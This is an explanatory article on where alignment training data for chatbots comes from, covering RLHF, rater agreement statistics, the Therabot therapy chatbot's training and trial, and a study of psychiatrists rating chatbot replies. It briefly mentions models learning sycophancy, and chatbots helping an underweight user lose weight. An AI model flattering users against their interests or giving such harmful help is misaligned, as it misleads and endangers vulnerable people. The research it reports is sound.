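# Practitioner-written, simulated and real conversation data for aligning conversational AI

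## Where the training data of a conversational model comes from

A conversational AI such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, and its developer trains it in two phases. In pretraining, the model processes trillions of words and word fragments, many of them from the web, and learns to predict which fragment comes next. This gives it most of its knowledge but no consistent way of dealing with people. Alignment training then shapes how it behaves towards users, and uses examples of good replies and judgments about which replies are better. Developers get these from licensed professionals, paid raters without professional training, conversations in which a model plays one or both sides, and records of real use. How sound each source is depends partly on the stage of training it is used in.

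### From text predictor to assistant

A pretrained model continues text rather than answering it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?" A pretrained model may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because that extends the pattern. After alignment training, it replies that the capital is Paris.

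*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the stages of the standard route from one behaviour to the other. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote replies to about 13,000 prompts. The next stage uses preference data, meaning judgments of which of two or more responses is better. The contractors ranked four to nine model replies to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs.

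The developers then trained a reward model on these judgments. Given a prompt and a reply, it outputs a score for how much the raters would like the reply. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the chat model generated replies to about 31,000 further prompts, and the reward model scored them in place of the contractors. The training algorithm then adjusted the chat model to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model limited the damage from flaws in the reward model.

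The training had such a large effect that raters preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Lambert explains that fine-tuning, which teaches by imitation, pushes the model towards particular words, while preference training, which uses judgments, works on whole replies and also shows the model what to avoid.

Training methods have changed considerably since 2022. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes Direct Preference Optimization, which skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on the comparisons. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers of commercial systems rarely go through the training sequence only once, and they keep updating the preference data, safety policies and reward models. Much of the newer reinforcement learning uses mathematics and programming tasks,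 where a computer can check the answer. A reply to a frightened or lonely person can't be checked this way, so the examples and judgments still matter for that kind of behaviour.

### How choices become scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcome of paired comparisons. If reply A has the score rA and reply B the score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

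If a warm reply scores 2.0 and a blunt one 1.0, the gap is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73. The reward model predicts that raters would choose the warm reply about 73 times in 100. With a gap of 3, they would choose it about 95 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would again give about 73, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores.

Training tries to minimize the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the warm reply and 1.31 if the rater chose the blunt one, and the correction is much stronger in the second case.

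Over many judgments of the same pair, the gap settles where the predicted share matches the observed share. If seven raters in ten prefer the warm reply, it settles at about 0.85. The formula doesn't record why they preferred it, so the gap would be the same if seven in ten chose a reply only because it was longer. Careless raters who choose at random shrink the gap, but more data can offset this. Annotator bias, a consistent lean that comes from the rater and not from the response, moves the gap in one direction, and more data from the same people will only reinforce it. Lambert names several biases that pass from the data into models, including a preference for length, a preference for certain formatting, and sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or of the user's interests.

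Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had captured the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. They also tested whether reward models trained on some contractors' choices could predict those of others. The models were 72.4% accurate for contractors in the training data and 69.6% accurate for those left out. The drop was small, but all the contractors did the same job under the same instructions.

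### Four sources and four jobs

Practitioner data consists of dialogues, ideal responses, ratings or guidelines from people with a professional qualification in the field. A lay rater is someone recruited to judge or write responses who has no such training. In a simulated dialogue, a model or an actor plays at least one side. A user simulator is a language model that plays the user so that developers can train or test an assistant against it. A conversation log records a real person using a deployed system for their own purposes.

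The largest developers use all four. The European Union requires them to publish summaries of their training data, using a template that treats user data and synthetic data as separate sources, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings, along with synthetic data from OpenAI's earlier models and data that "experienced professionals" created to represent real knowledge work. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists synthetic data, preference data, and chats from users who allow it or who send feedback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 also mentions paid crowd workers, whose tasks include choosing between responses and testing safety. OpenAI's shorter *Training Data Summary Pursuant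 to California Civil Code Section 3111* mentions "human trainers" without separating those who hold a qualification from those who do not. None of these documents gives the share that each source contributes, so readers cannot tell from them what a model learned from each source.

Training data also differs in its role. It can consist of user messages, model replies, judgments of those replies, or rules for what makes a reply good. For InstructGPT, these came from mostly different groups. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, contractors wrote the example replies and ranked the model's replies, and OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions for ranking.

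Lambert gives two replies to the message "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." One bluntly tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while the other is warmer, calling the reaction normal and suggesting a single quick rehearsal. The message can serve as a test case for what each source of data might contribute to training.

| Source | The user's words | The model's reply | The judgment | The rule |
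|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioner, e.g. a clinical psychologist | A role-played client who mentions earlier panic attacks only when asked | A reply that asks whether this happens before every talk | Ranks a reply that asks above one that only soothes | "Find out how severe the panic is before offering techniques" |
| Lay rater | A message from memory of their own nerves | Friendly advice of the sort a colleague might give | Picks the warmer of the two replies | An opinion on how an assistant ought to sound |
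| Simulation | A model-written user who turns down the first suggestion | A reply from a stronger model | A score from a model that applies a written checklist | A draft guideline for people to correct |
| Log | The message as someone really typed it | Whatever the deployed model answered | "That helped", a thumbs-down, or silence | None, unless someone infers one |

A source can be strong in one column of the table and weak in another. Only the log has a user who really has to speak tomorrow, but its judgment is whatever that user felt in the moment. Outside raters can misread what the user wanted, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge of their contractors, who had not written most of the prompts. The person who wrote the message could judge the reply instead, but Lambert reports doubts about that too, since that person may be swayed by flattery. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues,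 2024) uses users' own judgments, which it extracts from the follow-up messages in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

Simulation is attractive mainly because the alternatives are slow. *A Survey on Recent Advances in Conversational Data Generation* (Soudani, Petcu and colleagues, 2026) describes crowdsourced dialogue as costly, prone to annotation bias and ill suited to specialised fields. Most of the synthetic methods it reviews create a seed, such as a topic or a user profile, have a model write the turns, and filter out incoherent or inconsistent conversations. The simulated users may still not resemble real ones. A common worry is that models trained on model-written text will grow narrower with each round. Lambert thinks developers can largely avoid this by filtering the text and mixing in human data.

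On his account, synthetic data has already replaced human-written example replies, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems, because strong models now write better answers at scale than most people can. It is less clear whether synthetic data can also replace human judgments of replies. Academic studies find that synthetic judgments do about as well as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Preference data works best when it compares replies from the current family of models, so if a developer pays a psychologist to rank replies, her rankings lose value as the model changes, though a guideline she writes should stay useful for much longer.

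### What a professional licence certifies

In most countries, a licence to practise medicine or psychology certifies that the holder has completed an approved course of study, worked under supervision and passed an examination. It also makes the holder answerable to a body that can revoke it. The licence is good evidence of knowledge and of a minimum standard of safe conduct with patients.

A clinical licence is weaker evidence of skill at alignment work than of clinical skill. No licensing examination tests whether a candidate can write a chatbot's reply for millions of strangers, or choose between two paragraphs from a conversation the candidate took no part in. Unlike a clinician seeing a patient, one who rates text cannot watch the person's face, ask another question, or change course next week if the advice was poor, and rarely learns what became of the user. Two licensed clinicians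 may also judge the same reply differently. The licence should count most where the work draws on knowledge of the field, such as catching a dangerous suggestion or writing a rule about when to refer someone to emergency care. Its value is less obvious when the choice is between two safe replies in different tones.

OpenAI's contractors needed no licence, but they had to pass a screening test of labelling work, which measured their sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and their ability to spot harmful output. The screened contractors still agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a second group hired without the test.

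### How to read agreement between raters

Those percentages are raw agreement, the share of items on which raters reach the same judgment. It is the simplest measure of inter-rater agreement, but it can mislead badly when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters check 100 replies for safety, and each marks 90 as safe and 10 as unsafe. If only 3 replies are marked unsafe by both, the raters still agree on 86 of the 100, even though each marked as safe 7 of the 10 replies that the other marked unsafe.

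Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater gave out the same number of each label, but at random. In the example, pₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the scale in *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine*, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are fair, from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, from 0.61 to 0.80 good, and above 0.80 excellent. Shi and colleagues compared how GPT-4 and human experts recognised feedback in users' messages, and found a kappa of 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction. If chance agreement in a choice between two replies is one half, the 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's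 contractors corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45.

Kappa in this form suits categories. For scores, such as empathy from 1 to 5, researchers more often report the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the total variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. The rest comes from the raters and from error. An ICC of 0.5 means the two parts are about equal, as *Reliability of DNA methylation measures using Illumina methylation BeadChip* explains for laboratory measurements, and a negative value means that the true figure is close to zero. If all the replies are about equally good, the ICC can be low even though the raters' scores are close together.

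The orthopaedics paper gives two common scales for describing ICC values in words, and an ICC of 0.62 is "good" on one and "moderate" on the other. It advises readers to go by the 95% confidence interval instead of the single estimate. The value also depends on which version of the ICC is used. If one rater always scores a point lower than a colleague, the difference lowers an ICC for absolute agreement but not an ICC for consistency. *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning*, a study of scans of heel-bone fractures, used absolute agreement and reported the reliability of the raters' average, which is higher than that of a single rater. By the standard conversion, a single-rater ICC of 0.40 becomes 0.67 for the mean of three raters, even though the ratings are the same.

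High agreement does not show that the raters are right, since people with the same bias agree very well.

### Why counselling and medicine supply so many of the tests

This is partly because these fields agree on who counts as an expert, have established rating scales, and can involve mistakes grave enough to justify the expense of a careful study. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes evaluations on suicide and self-harm, on disordered eating, and on two health benchmarks. Real transcripts are confidential and hard to obtain, so researchers tend to use actors and simulated clients. Professional and simulated data are therefore used together more often here than elsewhere.

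Ordinary use of a conversational model differs from conversations with people in distress, so only some findings carry over. In the sample of customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues classified in 2022, 45.6% asked the model to generate text and only 8.4% were chat. One of the paper's example prompts asks for a short story about a bear at the beach, and there is no professional licence for judging such stories. Findings about how training works, such as how a shared bias passes into a reward model, should hold in any field, but findings about content, such as how long to listen before giving advice, may hold only for people in distress.

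A claim that data is "sound" should therefore specify what the data can teach, to whom, and which test showed this. Soudani and colleagues distinguish two kinds of test for generated dialogue. An intrinsic test examines the data itself, for instance by asking people whether a conversation seems natural. An extrinsic test trains a model on the data and measures how well that model performs. Data can pass an intrinsic test and fail an extrinsic one. For example, a psychologist may find a simulated session entirely believable, but a model trained on a thousand such sessions may still handle a real client badly.

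## The Therabot chatbot and its three successive training sets

Therabot is a chatbot for treating mental health problems that researchers at Dartmouth College began developing in 2019. The clinical psychologist Nicholas Jacobson and the psychiatrist Michael Heinz lead the project. Their team tried three kinds of training data in turn: conversations from online support forums, transcripts of psychotherapy training videos, and dialogues that team members wrote themselves. The team gave the first two models much the same opening message, so it is easy to see how each source shaped the replies. Both models failed, and the details come from 2025 interviews in which Jacobson paraphrased from memory.

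### Forum posts

The forums offered plenty of text and seemed to help people. Jacobson told Depresh Mode, a mental health podcast, that cancer survivors with access to such forums had better mental health than those without. The team trained a model on hundreds of thousands of forum conversations and then typed, "I'm feeling depressed, what should I do?" According to Jacobson in *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025), an episode of the podcast What's Your Problem?, the model replied that it felt depressed every day, struggled to get out of bed and wanted its life to be over.

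The model was imitating its training examples. On a support forum, a post about depression often draws replies from people who are depressed themselves and describe how it feels. A survivor's story can comfort a cancer patient because the person telling it lived through the illness. The model had no experience of recovery, so its replies expressed only despair.

*Curating a Large-Scale Motivational Interviewing Dataset using Peer Support Forums* (Welivita and Pu, 2022) indicates how common the pattern is. In its sample of replies to distressed Reddit users, about 17% of the sentences disclosed something personal about the writer, compared with about 2% in replies by professional counsellors.

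### Therapy videos

The team next trained the model on transcripts of recorded therapy sessions, according to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025). The transcripts came from thousands of videos used to train psychologists. Some showed real patients who had agreed to take part, and others showed actors. When the team typed the same message about depression, the new model answered "Mm-hmm", and then "Go on". Within about five turns it usually traced the user's problems to a parent, although the user had not mentioned one.

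In a consulting room, "mm-hmm" comes with a nod and encourages a patient who is already talking. A transcript records only the word, which doesn't help someone who has typed a question. The remarks about parents may have arisen in a similar way. A therapist who brings up a patient's mother normally does so after hearing something about her, but the model learned to make such remarks without that reason. By Jacobson's account, the team judged only about one in ten of this model's replies to be both personal to the user and clinically appropriate.

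Jacobson concluded that the problem was the data, not the models. This fits what the models wrote, though language models of that period were much weaker than today's, and a modern one might make better use of the same transcripts. Even so, this is a clear case of professional data failing, even though the therapists were qualified and some of the patients were real. Talking to someone in a room is a different job from answering them in writing. The same thing could happen outside therapy, for instance if a company trained a written help service on transcripts of its phone calls.

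### Dialogues written from treatment manuals

The Therabot team worked through manuals for psychotherapies that randomised trials had supported. These manuals set out a treatment session by session so that different therapists can deliver it the same way. The team kept the techniques that suit typed conversation. In Jacobson's view, these include most of cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. For each technique, a writer invented a patient with a particular problem and personality and wrote both sides of the conversation. The therapist's lines were the replies the team wanted from Therabot. A second team member reviewed every dialogue before it went into the training data.

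The dialogues partly departed from therapists' usual practice. A psychologist may spend three to six hours on assessment before offering any treatment, but the team found early on that users wouldn't accept a chatbot that kept asking questions and gave nothing back. Therabot therefore starts with whatever problem the user brings. This could be a drawback. Dominic Candido, a psychologist not involved in the project, told Valley News (2026) that good therapy begins with working out who the patient is before deciding what to do.

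In other respects, the data carries over professional habits. Jacobson told Hepburn in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now* that if a user writes "I love you", Therabot should ask what makes them feel that way and not return the affection. If a user holds a distorted belief about themselves, it should ask questions that lead them to examine the belief, which guards against sycophancy. Much of the data deals with people in crisis, because the team decided Therabot should keep talking to them instead of ending the conversation.

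Jacobson has called the writers experts, but has also said they were postdoctoral researchers, graduate students and undergraduates in his group. Few undergraduates could hold a clinical licence, so the set is only partly practitioner-written in the strict sense. Psychologists and psychiatrists advised the team throughout, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*. The professional knowledge in the dialogues seems to come at least as much from the tested manuals and the review as from the writers' qualifications. Therabot is therefore weak evidence that developers need licensed people to write their examples.

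By Jacobson's count, more than 100 people spent over 100,000 hours on the project, or about 50 years of full-time work for one person. That total includes work other than writing, and he has not said how the hours were divided. The number of dialogues is also unclear. When the podcast host asked whether the team had written the equivalent of thousands of hours of sessions, Jacobson answered "hundreds of thousands", but the team could not have scripted that many hours of therapy in 100,000 hours of work. He may have been counting something else, such as single exchanges.

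About six months before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the team judged that nine in ten of Therabot's replies met its standard. It then spent about two years looking for dangerous replies. In one common failure, a user who is underweight and has an eating disorder asks for help losing weight, and the model gives it, as most models will. Each time the team found such a gap, it wrote new examples to close it, and it continued until it found no more.

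The dialogues stayed useful as the model changed, unlike the rankings of replies described in the previous section. Jacobson said the team kept the same data as it moved to newer models, and that this kept Therabot's behaviour fairly consistent.

### The 2025 trial

Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues published the first results in *NEJM AI* in March 2025, in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They recruited 210 adults from across the United States through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list, whose members could seek other treatment. For four weeks the app prompted its users every day to start a conversation. They could then use it for another four weeks without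 the prompts.

About 95% of the Therabot group used the app, and those who did sent 260 messages on average and spent a little over six hours on it. The group's symptoms fell significantly more than the control group's at four and eight weeks, in all three conditions. According to Dartmouth's release, the average reductions after eight weeks were 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety, and 19% for concerns about weight and body image.

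Those percentages compare Therabot's users with their own starting point. Depression and anxiety often ease over two months without any treatment, and people tend to join a trial when they feel particularly bad. Therabot's benefit is the difference between its users' improvement and that of the people on the waiting list, which will be smaller than those percentages if the waiting-list group also improved.

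Users also rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a human therapist. Jacobson considers this bond necessary for the treatment to work. Heinz told Valley News that some users seemed disappointed when the trial ended, and he accepts that people may become attached to a friendly-looking robot.

During the first half of the trial, Jacobson read nearly every message, usually within an hour. Separate models estimated how much danger a user was in. If the risk was high, a red button in the app with links to emergency and crisis services began to flash, and the team received an alert. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies.

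One kind of inappropriate reply surprised the team. Several users described symptoms of a sexually transmitted infection and asked how to treat it, and Therabot gave them advice when it should have told them to see a doctor. Jacobson thought the advice was fairly reasonable, but staff contacted all of these users and recommended that they see a doctor.

### Whether the dialogues caused the improvement

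The trial can't show that the expert dialogues made Therabot effective, although the summary of Heinz and colleagues on their research centre's website says the dialogues "resulted in" a clinically effective chatbot. Everyone in the Therabot group received a package: a language model, its training on the dialogues, an app that prompted them daily, crisis tools, staff who read along, and the encouragement of getting help straight away instead of waiting. The control group received none of it, so any part of the package could have produced some of the improvement.

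The underlying language model could well explain part of Therabot's performance. Heinz told Valley News that the team had trained its own model from scratch, but Jacobson told Hepburn that the trial used Falcon and Llama 2, two openly available models, which the team had fine-tuned. Both models had gained broad knowledge in pretraining. Therabot's advice on infections probably came from that knowledge, since dialogues based on psychotherapy manuals are unlikely to have taught it. Some of the replies that helped people may have come from it too.

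A direct test would give everyone the same app and underlying model, but the model would be trained on the dialogues for half the participants and only instructed to act as a therapist for the other half. Commercial apps commonly use such an instruction. Jacobson believes it is the least effective way to get sound treatment from a model, but his trial did not test it.

Other researchers have used designs that come closer. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* compared two versions of the Woebot chatbot over two weeks, one with generative AI and one that followed fixed rules, to isolate the effect of the generative part. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or a group that only filled in questionnaires.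 A comparison with ChatGPT can show whether a specialised product does better than a general one, but the two may differ in much more than their training data.

The best evidence that the dialogues mattered comes from before the trial, when the share of acceptable replies rose from about one in ten to nine in ten. This large rise is consistent with the earlier models' failures. But the team graded the replies itself, by the same standard it had used to write the examples, and Jacobson does not say in his interviews how many people did the grading or how well they agreed. The underlying models may also have improved between the two assessments. A high score shows that Therabot had learned to reply as the team wanted, but it doesn't show that those replies helped patients.

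### Since the trial

Therabot is still not open to the public. In July 2026, Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) described it as in beta testing, with several trials finishing or about to start. Jacobson had earlier mentioned versions for young adults and for people with cannabis use disorder, and a trial comparing Therabot with human therapists. That trial would show how good Therabot is, but not how much the dialogues contribute to its performance.

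Jacobson and Heinz have also founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring the chatbot to market, so they have a commercial interest in the results of later trials. Dartmouth News' *Brian Pogue and Nick Jacobson to Receive Innovation Awards* (2026) credits Jacobson with work on licensing the technology and finding money for the company. In August 2026, Heinz could not tell Valley News when or whether Therabot would reach the market.

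The 2025 trial alone produced roughly 26,000 messages from real users, estimated from averages. Heinz says the team has never trained on conversations from its studies. Doing so would require every participant's consent, and removing names would not be enough to hide their identities. Therabot has therefore learned its treatment from invented patients.

### Role-play and coding

When one writer scripts both sides of a conversation, the patient is only as stubborn as the writer chooses. Role-play partly avoids this problem because each player has to respond to someone else's words. For *KokoroChat* (2025), Qi, Kaneko and colleagues paired trained counsellors, with one playing the counsellor and the other the client, and collected 6,589 long dialogues in Japanese. The person playing the client also gave feedback on each session. However, the client is still not in real distress, and a counsellor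 in that role knows what a cooperative client is supposed to do. Machine-generated counselling sessions, which a later section covers, are much cheaper than either method.

Trained people can also label existing text. Welivita and Pu took 1,000 dialogues from Reddit and 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from CounselChat, a website where professional counsellors answer questions from the public. They then paid twelve people with counselling training, recruited through the freelance platform Upwork, to sort 17,261 sentences from the replies into 15 types. Most of the types came from a standard scheme for assessing motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that tries to draw out a person's own reasons for change.

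The paper compares total counts, but the counsellors wrote about a third more sentences than the peers. Shares of all labelled sentences, calculated from the same counts, better indicate what a model would learn by imitation.

| Type of sentence | Counsellors | Peers |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information | 37.8% | 16.9% |
| Advises without permission | 14.7% | 12.1% |
| Advises with permission | 4.3% | 0.9% |
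| Reflects the person's words back | 10.8% | 11.3% |
| Asks a question | 7.9% | 8.6% |
| Expresses support or sympathy | 4.3% | 11.3% |
| Discloses something personal | 1.8% | 16.9% |

The counsellors asked more questions and reflected more of what people had said by total count, but these differences disappear when the counts are converted to shares. The large differences are that counsellors gave more information, while peers offered more sympathy and talked more about themselves. The setting probably explains part of this, since a counsellor who answers a public question in a single post has little reason to ask anything back.

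The counsellors did not always follow the standard either. Under the scheme, advice given without permission is a fault, and 77% of the counsellors' advice was given without permission, compared with 93% of the peers'. A model that imitated the counsellors would learn this fault along with their knowledge. Welivita and Pu suggest editing the data before training, for instance by deleting replies that confront the person and turning some yes-or-no questions into reflections. They would keep the peers' warmth and add the techniques the peers lacked.

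Labelling was also far cheaper than writing. Two people labelled each batch of ten dialogues, and each was paid $10 for about half an hour's work. The first round for all 2,000 dialogues took about 200 hours and cost about $4,000 before bonuses. At the same rate of $20 an hour, the 100,000 hours spent on Therabot would have cost $2 million. The two projects produced different things, since labels alone do not give a model a better reply to imitate. But labels can show which existing replies are worth imitating, and a small research group can afford them.

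The labels were less certain than the final agreement rate suggests. In the first round, the two labellers for each sentence chose the same type only 41% of the time, with a kappa of 0.34, which counts as fair. The four labellers who had agreed best with their partners then settled the disputes, and agreement rose to 88%. However, they saw the two competing labels and were told to pick one if it fitted, so they were bound to agree with somebody most of the time. The 41% is a better guide to how often two trained people, working separately, choose the same type for a sentence.

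## Three psychiatrists rating the same 360 responses

In the previous section, people with some counselling training labelled counsellors' sentences separately and chose the same label only 41% of the time. Better-qualified raters do not necessarily agree more. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate the same 360 chatbot replies on eight qualities, and found poor agreement on all of them. They argue that the psychiatrists disagreed because they hold different principles, so averaging their ratings would teach a model a standard that none of them holds. The data supports this well for one quality and less well for the other seven.

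### The replies and the rating scale

The researchers invented messages from users with problems such as depression, psychosis, addiction and ADHD. The problems varied in severity, and some users described theirs more openly than others. One user with a drinking problem says only that an after-work routine has become more elaborate, while another admits to drinking far more than ever. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages.

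The psychiatrists scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, using a shared rubric that described what each score meant. A 5 was always the best score, so a 5 for severity of harm meant no foreseeable harm. After a 90-minute practice session in which they discussed their differences, the psychiatrists worked separately, without knowing which model had written which reply. They produced 8,640 ratings. The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes.

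### How far the psychiatrists agreed

| Factor | ICC | Alpha | Mean, A | Mean, B | Mean, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
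| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The last three columns give the average score from each psychiatrist, labelled A, B and C in the paper. Jafari and colleagues count an ICC below 0.40 as poor, and no factor reached 0.30. The ICC for all factors pooled was 0.27, so only about 27% of the variation in scores came from real differences between the responses.

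Alpha here is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and is read like kappa. It was −0.203 for boundaries, which covers how clearly a reply states the chatbot's limits and recommends professional help. The researchers take this to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low.

That is true of the level of the scores, but it doesn't mean the psychiatrists had opposite views about which replies were better. Suppose one rater gives three replies 4, 4 and 5, and another puts them in the same order but gives them 2, 2 and 3. Alpha is about −0.36, because the two-point gap on each reply is larger than the typical gap between any two scores in the set. The ICC for absolute agreement, the version in the table, is 0.14. The psychiatrists' scores on boundaries also had a slightly positive ICC and a negative alpha, and a steady gap between strict and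 lenient raters is enough to cause that pattern. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends checking for such a gap by comparing the ICC for absolute agreement with the ICC for consistency, but Jafari and colleagues reported only absolute agreement.

A's average for boundaries was 1.69 points above C's, a large gap on a scale whose top and bottom are four points apart. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2.

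### Suicide and self-harm

The researchers measured disagreement on each reply as the average distance of the three psychiatrists' scores from their mean. For example, two scores of 4 and one of 5 give a distance of 0.44. The distance averaged 0.46 for replies about ADHD, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.60 for suicide. Seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm.

Replies about hallucinations scored marginally higher than those about suicide (0.602 against 0.598), although Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most disputed categories. The difference between suicide and ADHD is probably real but small, at about 0.14 points (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26), with only 36 replies in each category.

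The researchers suggest that psychiatrists tolerate different amounts of risk and differ on how directive a chatbot should be with a suicidal user. The raters may also have had less room to disagree about the ADHD replies, since their scores can't differ much if almost every reply earns a 4 or a 5. Either way, this panel's labels would be least reliable for some of the conversations where a bad reply could do the most harm.

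### Three clinical outlooks

In the interviews, each psychiatrist described a different way of judging. A, a child and adolescent psychiatrist with four years' experience, first asked of every reply, "could this hurt someone?" Replies that avoided harm generally passed, even if they offered little else. B had treated adults for 13 years and cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help. B could fail a safe reply if it was so cold that the user would close the chat and never try again.

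C, who had eight years' experience with both children and adults, paid particular attention to culture and social circumstances. C wanted chatbots to state their limits openly because they lack information about how isolated a user is or whom the user could turn to. C gave a high score for boundaries only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply was not presented as therapy and suggested professional help.

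This kind of professional outlook is a form of annotator bias. Both standards are defensible, but a developer who hired only psychiatrists like C, rather than ones like A, would end up with a chatbot that constantly adds disclaimers. Raters' demographic backgrounds can have similar effects, which a later section covers.

### What averaging does to a split panel

When psychiatrist A gave a reply a 4 for boundaries, psychiatrist C nearly always gave it a 2. In the rubric, a 4 means that the reply states its role clearly, and a 2 means that it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A model trained on the average of the two scores would learn to rate the reply a 3, which means that it has a partial disclaimer and is slightly too directive, although neither psychiatrist thought so.

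Reward models more often learn from comparisons, which give a different result. Suppose 60% of experts prefer a reply without a disclaimer and 40% prefer the same reply with one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model learns to score the reply without the disclaimer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so the scores still reflect the split at this stage.

The split disappears in the reinforcement learning that follows. Without any restraint, the chat model should always give the plain reply, because it scores 0.41 higher. In practice, the penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model limits this. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the ideal result of this training. If the two replies were equally likely beforehand, the odds of the plain reply become (0.6/0.4)^β, where β is the strength of the push towards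 high scores.

| Strength of the push (β) | Share of plain replies after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |
| No restraint | 100% |

At a strength of 1, the model would reproduce the experts' split. At 10, a view held by two in five experts would appear in about one reply in 60. As Halpern and colleagues point out, many developers also reduce the judgments on each pair to a majority vote before training, so the reward model's training data no longer shows any disagreement. With many candidate replies, pooled comparisons can also favour a bland reply that most people find acceptable over a distinctive one that some love and others hate.

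The same arithmetic applies outside psychiatry, such as when raters of ordinary chat split 60 to 40 over jokes or bullet points. Losing the minority's view matters less there than in a conversation about suicide.

### How much of the disagreement is principled

C's ratings on boundaries are the best evidence that the psychiatrists differed on principle. C had a rule, could explain it, and applied it to nearly all the responses. C gave the lowest average on five of the six quality factors but the highest on both harm factors, so C was not simply a harsh marker.

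Jafari and colleagues seem to have misread those harm scores. They write that higher scores mean more harm, and conclude that C saw the replies as more dangerous and less helpful than the others did. But the rubric they printed defines 5 as no foreseeable harm, so C's averages of about 4.7 and 4.8 mean C found the replies less dangerous than the others did. If C had used the scale the other way round, averages that high would mean C judged most of the 360 replies likely to lead to death or serious decline, which is hard to believe. C may still have had a coherent outlook, but the harm scores don't support the one the researchers describe.

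Some of their other evidence is weaker than it looks. They report that C gave a 2 for boundaries to 96% of the replies that A rated 4. Since C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies, this is weak evidence of how C responded to the ones A liked. The researchers also found that scores for empathy and boundaries rose and fell together closely for B and hardly at all for C, and inferred that B and C understood these qualities differently. But C's boundaries scores hardly varied, so they couldn't have followed C's empathy scores closely, however C understood the two qualities.

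A more basic problem is that the panel had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so the study can't separate the effect of an outlook from that of personal habit. All three psychiatrists had trained in the United States, and they explained their approaches only after they had finished rating. A better test would use several psychiatrists for each outlook, have them declare it beforehand, and check whether those who share an outlook agree more. No psychiatrist rated the same reply twice, so some of the apparent disagreement may be inconsistency within one person. Jafari and colleagues accept most of these limits and call their result an "existence proof".

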